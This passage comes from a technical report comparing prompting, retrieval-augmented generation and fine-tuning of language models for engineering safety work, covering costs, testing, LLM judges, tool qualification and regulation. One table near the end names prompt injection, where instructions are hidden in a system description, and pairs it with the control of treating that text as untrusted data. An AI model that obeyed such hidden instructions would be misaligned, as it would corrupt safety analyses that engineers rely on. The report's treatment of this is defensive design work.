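A firm can combine methods, but their gains may overlap. On the reactor exams, retrieval from fixed-size chunks added 10.3 points to the unadapted model's score but 4.2 to the fine-tuned model's. If the gains from retrieval and fine-tuning had added up in full, the combination would have scored about 86% instead of 80%. The fine-tuned model had presumably already learned some of the handbooks' content from the practice questions.

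Adding fine-tuning to RAG helped even less at BMW. Sturm and colleagues tested two Llama models on the car manuals and found no detectable difference for either between RAG alone and RAG with a fine-tuned model. Once the right section was in the input, the models apparently needed no further training to answer simple questions about it.

Fine-tuning can still change how a model uses a passage. Aqib, Hamza and colleagues tested this on Canada's national building code in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering* (2025). They fine-tuned six open models, with 1 to 24 billion weights, on 991 examples, each containing a passage, a question and an answer. They then gave the models 445 test questions, each with the right passage, and reported that fine-tuning can improve the answers.

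It is hard to judge safety from this result because the scores measured how similar an answer was to the reference in wording and meaning. An answer that gives a wall's fire resistance as 45 minutes instead of 90 could score almost as well as the correct one. A model had written the reference answers by copying from the passages, so fine-tuning may mainly have taught the other models to give short answers in the same style. The researchers also told that model to avoid tables, where building codes often put their limits. The comparison of search methods may be more useful to engineers. Elasticsearch, a search program that uses BM25, found text closer to the right passages than the embedding methods did.

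A RAG system also has two models that a team can train, the embedding model that finds passages and the language model that writes the answer. *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) compared training them separately, together and in two phases. On general questions, all three strategies improved the answers by about the same amount, but they needed very different amounts of computing. The best choice depended partly on whether the training data recorded which passage answered each question. A firm that collects labelled examples should therefore have its experts note the clause they relied on, which takes little extra time while the document is open.

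### Why the results disagree

The studies differ most in whether the search could return the answer. At BMW, one ticket or manual section always contained it. The reactor handbooks gave background, so a passage on pump theory may explain the principle behind an exam question without identifying the correct option. Yasuno's graph could show that a dam requires a stability calculation, but usually not the values to use. Retrieval did best where it supplied the complete answer and less well where the model still had to work something out or find a missing number.

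The training material also differed. Sagor and colleagues trained on raw text, which contained the facts but no example questions and answers. The reactor exam study used thousands of official answers with explanations of the reasoning. BMW had even more questions, but its fine-tuned models still lost, so the number of examples can't be the whole explanation. The exams cover physics and engineering principles, such as how pumps behave, that apply to many questions and probably appeared often in the model's original training. A defect ticket records something that happened to one car, and learning one error code doesn't help with another.

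The form of the test may matter as much. The reactor exams and Yang and colleagues' test on the events of 2024, where fine-tuning beat an ordinary text search on factual knowledge, were both multiple choice. To pick an option, a model needs only to recognise the right answer or rule out the wrong ones. BMW's questions had no options, so the model had to produce the part number or setting itself. Engineers' questions at work rarely come with options, so a fine-tuned model that does well on an exam may do worse when an engineer asks it for a torque value. A team can easily check for this by removing the options from some of its test questions.

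Weak comparisons account for some of the remaining disagreement. Yasuno's comparison used different base models, and Sagor and colleagues' training seems to have failed. No study in this group compared a carefully developed prompt, a good text search and a well-trained model on the same questions. The comparisons were least fair to prompting, because several studies used an unadapted model with minimal instructions as the baseline and then credited the whole improvement to RAG or fine-tuning.

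The table below sorts the results by the data each team had and by whether the task mainly required facts, skill or form. The reactor exams required both facts and skill.

| Data available | Task | Study | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Facts | Sagor and colleagues | RAG improved on the unadapted model; training on raw text made it worse | Training probably failed |
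| Documents and over 10,000 generated questions per source | Facts | Sturm and colleagues | RAG beat fine-tuning | One passage always held the answer |
| Knowledge graph and 715 generated questions | Facts | Yasuno | Fine-tuning 2.92, graph 2.62 | Different base models, no ordinary text search |
| Handbooks and 3,577 official questions | Facts and skill | Hwang and colleagues | Retrieval 64.6%, fine-tuning 75.6%, both 79.8% | Multiple choice, possible near-copies in training |
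| 150 examples labelled by software | Skill | Jeon and colleagues | Detailed prompt 8 of 20, fine-tuning 13 of 20 | Few test problems, no retrieval |
| 1,283 samples from past risk analyses | Skill | *Beyond Words* | GPT-3.5 with RAG 47%, fine-tuned 83% | Obsolete models |
| One rulebook | Form | *MCERF* | Fine-tuning 0.86, all rules in the input 0.88 | Training and test used the same rulebook |
| 991 generated examples, with the right passage supplied | Form | Aqib and colleagues | Fine-tuning brought answers closer to the references | Similar wording can hide a wrong value |

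## Working out computing, staff and running costs

The most accurate method can still be the wrong choice if it costs too much to build or run. Cleaning documents, labelling examples and training the model are one-off costs. The running costs are a charge for the tokens each question uses, a fixed charge for hosting the model whether or not anyone uses it, and staff time to check the answers.

Suppose a firm's engineers ask 50,000 questions a year and an hour of their time costs $60. Using times from earlier sections and prices worked out below, the main items are:

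| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning documents for RAG | 71 hours, once | $4,260 |
| Labelling 200 examples | 400 hours, once | $24,000 |
| One hosted training run | 13,936 short examples | $13 |
| Tokens for RAG | $0.0034 a question | $171 a year |
| Hosting a fine-tuned model | $1.70 an hour, all year | $14,900 a year |
| Checking the answers | Two minutes each | $100,000 a year |

Checking costs more than everything else combined, but it is still good value if finding each answer by hand would take ten minutes, at a cost of $500,000 a year.

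### Memory and hardware for training

Memory usually decides which machine can train a model. In a common set-up, full fine-tuning needs 16 bytes for each weight: two for the weight, two for the direction in which to move it, four for a more precise copy and eight for two running averages. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs

8 billion × 16 bytes = 128 GB

plus room for the intermediate results of the computation. No ordinary graphics card has that much memory.

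Under LoRA, the frozen weights need only two bytes each, or 16 GB. Under QLoRA, they need half a byte each:

8 billion × 0.5 bytes = 4 GB

The added matrices still need the full 16 bytes per number. At rank 16, the matrices added to a typical 8-billion-weight model contain about 42 million numbers and take 0.7 GB. The intermediate results need additional memory, which grows with the length of the examples.

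Yasuno trained the model for Japan's river standards this way on a consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Three passes through the 715 examples took 28.5 minutes, and a trial with 100 examples took 4.4 minutes. At that speed, training on the car supplier's 80 hazard analyses would take about three and a half minutes, and the five training runs for cross-validation would take about 20 minutes. Hazard analyses are probably longer than Yasuno's questions, but even if training took ten times as long, it could run overnight.

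The reactor exam model was much larger, with 31 billion weights. Hwang and colleagues trained it with LoRA on one Apple workstation with 128 GB of memory. The frozen weights took up about half of that memory, whereas full fine-tuning would have needed 496 GB. To save memory, they processed one example at a time and recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them, which slows training.

Using a model takes less memory than training it. After training, Yasuno compressed the model to 4.9 GB, and it answered in 14.2 seconds on average. At that speed, one card could answer about 250 questions an hour, one at a time. The larger model took 31.1 seconds with the knowledge graph and 42.2 without it. Yasuno attributes most of the fine-tuned model's speed to its short answers, which averaged 284 characters, compared with more than 2,300 for the larger model.

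### The people each method needs

Few published sources give staff hours, so the times below are planning assumptions for a first version, except for the document and label hours worked out earlier. A firm should replace these assumptions with its own figures after a short trial.

| Method | Who | First version | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Safety engineer | 1 to 2 weeks | A few hours per revision |
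| | Software developer, for format checks | 2 to 3 days | Occasional fixes |
| RAG | Document controller and engineers | About 2 weeks | A few hours per new edition |
| | Developer who knows search | 4 to 8 weeks | About a day a week |
| Fine-tuning | Experts who approve labels | About 10 weeks for 200 hazard analyses | New labels when the task changes |
| | Machine-learning engineer | 3 to 6 weeks | 1 to 2 weeks per retraining |
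| On-site hosting | System administrator | 1 to 2 weeks | About half a day a week |

Half an hour of training can take weeks to set up. On Yasuno's Windows machine, the program for compressing the model hung without an error message because it was trying to run a Linux installer. The larger model returned empty answers through the serving software's standard interface, so Yasuno had to bypass it. Malformed output and time-outs also eliminated 89 of the 804 planned training questions. These faults are unrelated to rivers, but a safety engineer working alone could lose days to each one.

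Training can also fail silently, running to the end without changing the model. To guard against this, Hwang and colleagues had their program check that the model had trainable parameters and stop if the first few logged steps showed no change to make. An experienced machine-learning engineer would add such checks routinely, which is a good reason to hire one even for a small project.

Fine-tuning also has recurring costs. *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (tianpan.co, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model to a private copy of someone else's software, which needs new work whenever the original changes. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless there are safety or compliance concerns. That is enough time for another training run, but a team that has lost its machine-learning engineer may struggle to do one.

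### What a question cost at BMW

Sturm and colleagues published formulas for the cost of one question under each method. For the car manuals, they used GPT-4o at its mid-2025 Azure prices of $2.75 per million input tokens and $11 per million output tokens. An average question had 19 tokens and the instructions 300. The unadapted model's answers averaged 166 tokens, so a question cost

(19 + 300) × $2.75/million + 166 × $11/million = $0.0027

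With RAG, the input also contained ten passages of 107 tokens each and slightly longer instructions, while the answers fell to 55 tokens:

(10 × 107 + 19 + 350) × $2.75/million + 55 × $11/million = $0.0046

Creating the embeddings for all the manuals added about two cents in total. The fine-tuned model needed no passages and answered in 26 tokens:

(19 + 300) × $2.75/million + 26 × $11/million = $0.0012

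The fine-tuned model was cheaper than the unadapted one only because its answers were shorter. The researchers had set no limit on length, so an instruction to answer in one sentence might have reduced the unadapted model's cost by nearly as much.

Fine-tuning also has fixed costs. Training on 13,936 question-answer pairs of 34 tokens each cost about $13 at $27.50 per million tokens. Including the 300 tokens of instructions with every pair would raise this to $128. Hosting cost $1.70 an hour, which Microsoft charges even when nobody uses the model. In its cost guide, Microsoft advises customers to remove deployments they don't need.

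Fine-tuning saves $0.0034 per question compared with RAG, so the number of questions needed to cover the hosting is

$1.70 / $0.0034 = 500 an hour

Sturm and colleagues assumed that a firm retrains the model every week. Spreading the $13 retraining cost over the week raises the break-even point to about 520 questions an hour, or 88,000 a week. The firm with 50,000 questions a year averages fewer than six an hour, so hosting adds about $0.30 to the cost of each one. Switching the model off outside a 40-hour working week cuts the weekly hosting bill from $286 to $68, but the model would still need around 600 questions per working hour to pay for itself.

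Longer passages make fine-tuning more competitive on cost. BMW's defect tickets averaged 393 tokens, so answering a question about them with RAG cost $0.0124, and the break-even point fell to about 160 questions an hour. But the lower price of fine-tuning was worth little here because the fine-tuned model was usually wrong about the tickets.

### The same question at late-2026 prices

OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, gives $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-priced model. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists open models that customers can train with LoRA on the company's machines. The table applies these prices to BMW's token counts for the manuals. Other models would write answers of different lengths, so the figures are approximate.

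| Model | Unadapted, per 1,000 questions | RAG, per 1,000 questions | Fine-tuned, per 1,000 questions | One pass through the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2025) | $2.70 | $4.56 | $1.16, plus hosting | $13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $11.49 | $17.14 | Not offered | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.30 | $3.43 | Not offered | |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.11 | $0.17 | Not offered | |
| GPT-4.1 | | | $1.27 | $12 |
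| Qwen3.5-9B | $0.23 | $0.48 | $0.12 | $0.69 |

The old break-even of 500 questions an hour is largely out of date. If Azure still charges $1.70 an hour for hosting, a fine-tuned GPT-4o would have to answer about 780 questions an hour to be cheaper than RAG on GPT-6.1 Sol. It would not be cheaper than RAG on GPT-6 Luna at any volume, because Luna costs less per question even before hosting is added. Luna is the cheapest model on the list, and a firm would have to test whether it reads technical passages well enough.

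OpenAI lists no hourly hosting fee for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1. Without one, the savings over RAG on Sol would cover the $12 training cost after about 5,500 questions. But only existing customers can still train the model, and they will soon lose that option.

Qwen3.5-9B is open to anyone and almost free to train, but Thinking Machines' service for running models outside training is in beta and covers only the company's own Inkling models. A firm would probably have to pay to run its trained Qwen model elsewhere. It could instead train an open model on Azure, where Microsoft also charges for training by the token.

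The table leaves out several charges. OpenAI's search tool costs $2.50 per 1,000 searches, nearly 15 times what Luna's tokens cost for the same questions. A firm that runs its own search avoids this charge, and Sturm and colleagues treated their own search cost as negligible. Models that reason before answering also generate more tokens. If Sol generated 500 reasoning tokens, a RAG question would cost $0.0084 instead of $0.0034.

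Prompt caching, a discount on input text that the provider has recently processed, could make it much cheaper to put whole manuals in the context window. The three machine manuals in Hamilton and colleagues' test came to about 248,000 tokens. On Sol, storing them for 30 minutes costs $0.62 and each further question costs $0.025, compared with $0.017 for the 8,400 tokens that retrieval used. Twenty questions in that half hour would average about $0.055 each, but a single question would cost the full $0.62, so caching suits a busy shift or a planned review session.

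These prices will soon be out of date. According to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's community forum, the company cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% that summer. Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, costs about half the reduced price. The cost of a RAG question on the cheapest model in the series therefore fell from $0.0018 before the cut to $0.0002 in November. A budget should record the date of each price, and saving a fraction of a cent per question is not a good reason to choose a method.

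### Adding the cost of checking

Sturm and colleagues also included the cost of people, by extending a measure called cost-of-pass, the expected cost of getting one correct answer. Let G be the cost of running the model once and V the cost of checking its answer. The answer is right with probability S. If it is wrong, the user tries again with probability R and otherwise does the work by hand at cost H. The expected cost C is then

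C = G + V + (1 − S) × (R × C + (1 − R) × H)

C also appears on the right because a retry starts the process again. Collecting the terms with C gives

C = (G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)) / (1 − R(1 − S))

The researchers set V at $0.10 and H at $1. Assume a retry rate of 0.5 and the RAG cost of $0.0046. If 90% of answers are right,

C = (0.1046 + 1 × 0.5 × 0.1) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) = $0.16

and if only 30% are right,

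C = (0.1046 + 1 × 0.5 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) = $0.70

The model's fee is less than half a cent of the $0.16. Raising accuracy from 90% to 91% saves about $0.006, which is more than that fee. By the same arithmetic, GPT-6 Astra would be worth its extra cost over GPT-6 Luna if it answered three more questions in 100 correctly. This is why RAG was cheapest overall at BMW, despite having the highest cost per question before hosting.

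A model can also cost more than it saves. On the defect tickets, the unadapted model cost $1.43 per question, against $1 for doing the work by hand. Setting C equal to H in the formula shows when this happens. The retry rate cancels out, and the model saves money only if

S > (G + V) / H

With BMW's values, that means an accuracy above roughly 10%. A cost of $1.43 implies an accuracy of about 7% or less, whatever the retry rate. Such low accuracy is unsurprising, because the unadapted model had never seen the tickets.

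That threshold is low because BMW's check costs only $0.10. At $60 an hour, that pays for six seconds, enough to glance at an answer but not to open the cited clause and read its exceptions. If a proper check takes two minutes and the manual search takes ten, the model has to be right more than 20% of the time to save any work. If the check takes five minutes, that rises to 50%. Showing the source page beside the answer shortens the check, so it probably saves more than any change of model.

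The formula also assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. If the right document is missing from the index, every retry will fail. Users who know this should give up after one wrong answer, in which case C is about $0.20 at 90% accuracy and $0.80 at 30%.

### When a wrong answer gets through

The larger omission for safety work is that BMW's formula treats the checker as perfect. Suppose the checker misses a share *m* of the wrong answers, and each missed error costs E. The formula becomes

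C = (G + V + (1 − S)(*m*E + (1 − *m*)(1 − R)H)) / (1 − (1 − *m*)R(1 − S))

Take an error that costs $10,000, such as an unnecessary shutdown of a small production line. Assume that an engineer working by hand makes this error once in 1,000 questions, so a manual answer really costs $11 rather than $1. These are invented figures, again with a retry rate of 0.5:

| Accuracy | Cost of the check | Wrong answers missed | Expected cost |
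|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.10 | 5% | $53 |
| 90% | $2 | 1% | $13 |
| 95% | $2 | 1% | $7 |
| By hand | | | $11 |

With the quick check, using the model costs nearly five times as much as working by hand, although BMW's formula gave a cost of $0.16. Replacing the quick check with one that costs 20 times as much cuts the total cost by three quarters. The model is cheaper than working by hand only if it is also more accurate.

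Low accuracy is worse than it looks here because each wrong answer is another chance for the checker to miss an error. If the checker misses 5% of wrong answers, about one accepted answer in 180 is wrong when the model is right 90% of the time, and about one in ten when it is right only 30% of the time. Real checkers probably miss more than 5% of wrong answers that are fluent and cite the right document.

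This formula should exclude errors that could kill someone, since otherwise a large enough saving in staff time would seem to justify them. A firm should set a separate limit on how often such errors may occur and compare costs only among systems that meet it.

### Hosted and on-site models

A firm whose data must stay on site has fewer options, and it needs to find out exactly what its rules forbid. Some rules only require the data to stay in a certain country or region. OpenAI charges 10% more for keeping data in a region on its recent models, which adds about $17 a year to the example firm's token bill. Microsoft offers fine-tuning confined to one region, but only at two locations in the United States and one in Sweden.

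Hwang and colleagues write that nuclear utilities and national laboratories are often not allowed to send plant-related text to outside services. Regulators also want to be able to inspect a model's weights, training data and search index in one place. Closed models can't meet these conditions, however accurate they are.

The researchers' pipeline ran offline once built, but they had used an outside model to write the training explanations. Their exam questions were public, but a plant with confidential cases would need to run a model on its own machines for this step or have experts write the explanations.

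The cost of running an open model depends mainly on how busy the machine is. Sturm and colleagues estimated it for two Llama models on rented cloud machines, at maximum load and with a steady six users at a time. Using their token prices and five passages per question, a RAG question about the manuals costs:

| Model | Share of the machine's rent | Six users | Maximum load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | $11.86 an hour | $0.0069 | $0.0004 |
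| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | $2.96 an hour | $0.0005 | $0.0001 |

With six users, the larger model cost more per question than GPT-4o, even though it was given half as many passages. At maximum load, it cost about a tenth as much as GPT-4o. Even six people asking questions nonstop is heavy use for most engineering departments. At six questions an hour, the rent alone would be about $2 per question for the larger model and $0.50 for the smaller one.

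Buying a machine can be cheaper than renting one in the cloud, and a rented machine may not count as on site. If a workstation costs $6,000 and lasts three years, and an administrator spends half a day a week on it, then at 50,000 questions a year the machine costs $0.04 per question and the administrator $0.24. The total of $0.28 is about 80 times the token cost of RAG on GPT-6.1 Sol, but equals the cost of only 17 seconds of an engineer's time.

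The extra work caused by a less accurate model could easily cost more than the machine. If checking an answer takes two minutes and doing the work manually takes ten, each percentage point of accuracy is worth about $0.07 per question. If the on-site model is four points less accurate than the hosted one, the extra checking and manual work cost as much as the machine and its administrator together. BMW's open models became competitive with GPT-4o once both used RAG, so the accuracy gap may be small for looking up facts. It could be wider for hazard ratings, which depend more on the model's own judgement.

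Renting an open model from a host is a compromise, but hosts withdraw models too. On 12 June 2026, Thinking Machines retired both of the Llama models that BMW used. A firm that rents a model this way should download the weights and its trained matrices before it needs them, and check that it has a machine that can run them.

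## Testing, approving and maintaining the adapted system

The cost of using a model depends heavily on how often the system answers a firm's own questions correctly and how many of its errors reviewers miss. The firm has to measure both for itself, and should do so before anyone relies on the system and again after every significant change.

### Writing the test plan

The questions should come from real work, such as engineers' recent queries or hazard analyses finished after the team built the system, so that nobody could have tuned a prompt on them. Public tests can help a firm shortlist models, but they mostly cover general knowledge. *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) has 1,239 questions drawn from a nuclear engineering textbook, of which 750 need a yes or no, 206 a number and 283 a short phrase. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right, which is 30% of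 the whole test, so a team should score each type separately.

Someone should also check that each question has only one right answer. One numerical question is how much natural uranium it takes to make enriched fuel containing 1 kg of uranium-235, and the expected answer is 200 kg. The true figure depends on how much uranium-235 remains in the waste, which isn't given. For fuel enriched to 3%, it is about 183 kg if the waste contains 0.2% and 219 kg if it contains 0.3%. Yuchi and colleagues accept small deviations from the expected number, which makes sense for calculations. But a limit copied from a document should have to match exactly, including its unit.

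Free-form drafts such as hazard lists need other measures. Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose comparing prompting alone, retrieval alone and their full process, which adds automatic checks and expert review. They would measure the share of the experts' hazards that the system finds, the share of its own items that are correct, and the time experts spend reviewing them. Experts would also rate whether the source supports each item directly, partly or not at all, or contradicts it. A longer list of hazards wouldn't count as a success unless review quality or source support also improved. This is sensible because a model can find more of the experts' hazards by listing more of everything. The plan doesn't set a sample size or pass mark, and the team hasn't carried it out yet.

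The test should grade errors by their consequences. For a system that answers questions about valve tests, a plant might set limits like these (the figures are invented):

| Result | Example, where the rule is six months | Most allowed in 300 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous error | "Every twelve months" | 0 |
| Costly error | "Every three months" | 6 |
| Minor error | "Every six months", with the wrong page number | 15 |
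| Needless refusal | "The documents do not say" | 15 |

About a fifth of the test questions should have no answer in the sources. The hardest are about a procedure that the team has removed from the index, as Rossi and colleagues did with the ship manuals. A confident answer to any of these questions counts as an error, and the team should grade its severity by what would happen if someone followed it.

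If a field already examines people on a task, its pass mark is a natural minimum for the system. For general reactor knowledge, that was the NRC's 80%. But 80% would be too low for looking up test intervals, since an engineer with the documents open should rarely get one wrong. If no exam exists, the firm can have its own engineers answer the same questions with their usual documents and use their score as the standard. *Pre-Flight* (2026), a test of aviation knowledge, used an informal version of this method, in which aviation professionals answered the questions at a trade fair stand. It concludes that even the strongest models fall clearly short of the reliability operations need.

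### Scoring the search and the answer separately

A single accuracy figure for a RAG system doesn't show whether the search or the model is at fault. Let *r* be the share of questions for which the search finds the passage, *a* the share of answers that are right when it does, and *b* the share that are right when it doesn't. The overall accuracy is

*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

If the search finds the passage 90% of the time, and answers are right 95% of the time with it and 30% without it, this gives

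0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 88.5%

One more percentage point of search success adds 0.65 points to the total, while one more point of accuracy with the passage adds 0.9. But the search has more room to improve. A perfect search would raise the total to 95%, whereas perfect use of the passages would raise it only to 93%. These are the effects of halving each kind of failure, and of refusing to answer when the passage is missing:

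| Change | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Search finds 95% of passages | 91.8% | 8.2% | 0% |
| 97.5% right with the passage | 90.8% | 9.2% | 0% |
| Refuses half the time when the passage is missing | 87.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| Always refuses when the passage is missing | 85.5% | 4.5% | 10.0% |

Improving search adds the most right answers, but a team can remove the most wrong ones by making the model reliably refuse when it has no source. Refusing also loses some right answers, but this matters little in safety work because those answers came from the model's memory and gave an engineer no source to check. Reliable refusal is hard to achieve, so a team should work on both.

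To measure the three figures, an expert marks the passage that answers each question, and a program records whether the search found it. If the search succeeds on 90% of 300 questions, only about 30 questions lack their passage, so a measured *b* of 30% could be off by 16 points either way. The team can get a better estimate by hiding the right passage for more questions.

It should measure *a* with the passages the search actually returns, including irrelevant ones. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five small open models on harmless factual questions. The models answered 82% to 92% correctly when the documents supplied the answer, but only 20% to 33% when the input included distracting documents and a limited amount of useful evidence.

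### When to trust an LLM judge

A program can check a number or a yes-or-no answer, but grading prose takes either an expert or an LLM judge. The usual measure of agreement between two graders is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

where *p* is the share of answers on which they agree and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

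Suppose an expert finds 20 wrong answers among 200. A judge that passes every answer agrees with the expert 90% of the time, but its κ is 0. Another judge catches 12 of the 20 wrong answers and rejects 6 right ones. It agrees with the expert 93% of the time and has a κ of 0.59, yet it misses 40% of the errors. The team should therefore also report the share of wrong answers the judge catches, with a separate figure for dangerous errors.

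Language model judges do best on narrow questions with a reference answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had Claude Opus 4.7 decide whether each answer matched a reference. On 100 examples, people agreed with its decisions 95% to 96% of the time (κ of 0.90 to 0.92).

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result for GPT-4o, which judged whether hazard analyses covered 29 broad principles. GPT-4o sometimes invented evidence, and its agreement with a keyword scanner was only κ = 0.39. No safety engineer graded the same analyses, so the scanner could also have been wrong. SAFARI's judge gave scores that tracked those of certified engineers, so a judge can work for hazard descriptions if a team checks it on that task.

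There may be too few natural errors to test the judge well, but a team can plant more by taking correct answers and changing six months to twelve, deleting an exception or citing the wrong edition. If the judge catches all 100 planted errors, its true miss rate for errors of that kind is below 3% at 95% confidence. Real errors may be subtler, so experts should also reread a random sample of the answers the judge passed. If the judge passes 950 answers and experts find three errors in a sample of 100, nearly 30 of the 950 are probably wrong.

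A judge that passes these checks can compare development versions, where an occasional mistake does little harm. For the final test, experts should grade every answer that could be dangerous.

### How many cases are enough

In large tests, the earlier formula for *n* error-free cases gives an upper limit on the error rate of roughly 3/*n* at 95% confidence, or about 1% for 300 cases. If the system makes one error in 300 cases, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the team would need 473 cases in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 1%.

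If 1% of answers were dangerous, a system handling 50,000 questions a year would give 500 dangerous answers, and reviewers who miss 5% of them would let 25 through. To show by testing alone that the rate is below one in 10,000, the firm would need about 30,000 error-free cases. A test of realistic size therefore can't justify removing the human review.

The effort needed to collect 300 cases depends on the task. An engineer who needs ten minutes to write a question about a procedure and mark the clause that answers it can prepare 300 in 50 hours. Severe cases for testing hazard ratings are harder to collect. If one case in ten is severe, the supplier would have to work through about 3,000 analyses to find 300 severe ones, and so far it has 20. Until it has far more, its engineers should rate severe events themselves, whichever adaptation method it uses.

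The firm can add to the test set while the system is in use. If an engineer answers five logged questions a week without seeing the model's answers, the firm gains 260 test cases a year. These can replace cases that developers have used to correct the system.

### Rules for engineering tools

Safety standards already cover software that helps engineers do their work. According to itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)*, the car standard's rules apply to analysis tools as well as compilers. A tool's confidence level (TCL) depends on whether its errors could introduce a fault into the product or leave one undetected, and on how likely someone is to catch those errors. A tool whose errors can't affect safety is TCL1. Any other tool is TCL1 if detection is very likely, TCL2 if it is moderately likely, and TCL3 if it is unlikely or the likelihood is unknown.

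Qualification is formal evidence that a tool is fit for its use, and a TCL1 tool does not need it. But Validas' *Tool Qualification for High Risk AI Applications* warns that the firm using such a tool must then verify everything it produces. Siemens criticises vendors who say that a tool has "achieved" a TCL. The same LLM could be TCL1 for a team that rates every hazard independently before comparing results and TCL3 for one that skims the model's table. Planted errors can also help a team determine the TCL, because the share that reviewers catch is direct evidence of how likely they are to detect an error.

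For TCL2 and TCL3, ISO 26262 offers four qualification methods: confidence from past use, an assessment of how the developer built the tool, validation of the tool, and development to a safety standard. A carmaker usually can't inspect how a company trained its model, and past use is weak evidence if the model keeps changing. That leaves validation, which gives an error rate with a wide margin of uncertainty for an LLM. Thoroughly checking the tool's output to keep it at TCL1 seems more realistic.

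IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, classifies tools by how their output can affect the safety system. In the 2010 edition, class T1 covers tools that contribute nothing to the system's code, such as text editors. T2 tools check the design or code, so they can miss a fault but not create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the code. An LLM that drafts requirements seems to be T1, the class with the lightest demands. But an omitted requirement can affect everything built afterwards, so a firm should probably apply stricter checks than the class requires.

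In aviation, DO-330 sets five qualification levels for tools. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that a firm can reuse a qualified tool without requalifying it only if the version, operating environment, requirements, qualification level and supporting records all stay the same. If the tool changes, an analysis of the change determines which evidence the firm must renew. These conditions are hard to meet with a hosted model that the provider can alter without notice.

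The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) takes a similar view of AI tools. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA (2026) says a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, if people rely on the output, the firm should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA adds that merely putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough. Its detailed guidance is still changing, and in June 2026 it published a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper for ten weeks of comment.

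Nuclear regulators have so far offered broader principles. In a 2024 joint paper, the Canadian, UK and US regulators considered AI uses in terms of how independently the system acts and how serious its failure would be. Existing quality rules apply in the meantime, and a utility should discuss its intended use with its regulator early.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained the models, among other duties. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model could become a provider itself, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. Even then, the firm has to document only its own changes and new training data. Prompting and RAG involve no training, so they don't count towards the threshold.

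Firms often don't know how much computing the original training took. If they can't estimate it, the law firm Freshfields explains, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for the models the Act treats as posing systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. Training takes roughly six operations per weight and token. If each of Hwang and colleagues' 3,577 examples had 1,000 tokens, three passes through them with a 31-billion-weight model would take

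6 × 31 billion × 3,577 × 1,000 × 3 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ operations

which is about 17,000 times below even the lower threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning in an engineering firm won't come close. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Separate duties apply to high-risk AI systems, and an amendment changed these in July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including some in critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components in products such as medical devices. Machinery will mostly follow its own regulation instead. The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", so a function that only assists users isn't automatically high-risk if its failure wouldn't endanger anyone.

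A tool that drafts documents for engineers to check is probably not a safety component. If the firm later builds the same model into a device or lets it operate equipment, it must assess the new use from the start.

### Hazard analysis of the tool itself

An LLM tool for safety analysis can contribute to an accident, for example by omitting a hazard that nobody else notices. In *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) identified risks in how such tools behave and in how people work with them. Tetteh and colleagues went further and turned the analysis into working controls.

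Their tool helps with system-theoretic process analysis. The researchers treated the tool as the system under study, with the model, the automatic checks and the engineer each controlling part of it. For each action, they asked what would happen if it didn't occur, occurred when it shouldn't, came at the wrong time or lasted too long or too briefly. This led to controls such as these:

| What could go wrong | Control |
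|---|---|
| A model call leaves no record | Log every call, with the time, model and settings |
| The model or its instructions change between runs | Record the version of both for each run |
| A report goes out with unresolved errors | Block the PDF and email until the checks pass or an engineer gives a written reason |
| Someone hides instructions in the system description | Treat the description as untrusted data |

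The software also creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and type of failure. The model must fill in each entry or explain why the combination doesn't apply, so it can't silently skip any. Other checks flag vague wording such as "adequate" and standards missing from a reference list.

A firm that copies this design should change two details. By default, the log stores only checksums of the prompts and answers. These can confirm that a saved text is genuine but can't recover a lost one, so a safety record should keep the full text. The tool also recorded eight incomplete responses from one model as "not applicable". A reviewer could mistake that for a completed assessment that ruled out the hazard, so "failed" would be a safer label.

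The researchers tested the tool's instructions with 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as invented standards. Adding 21 task-specific rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05. The size of the gain is uncertain because the researchers wrote both the rules and the scoring guide, and no practising safety engineer scored the answers. The results better support the broader lesson that instructions should name the particular faults to avoid.

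### Updating and retesting

The three methods need different work when something changes:

| Event | Prompting | RAG | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
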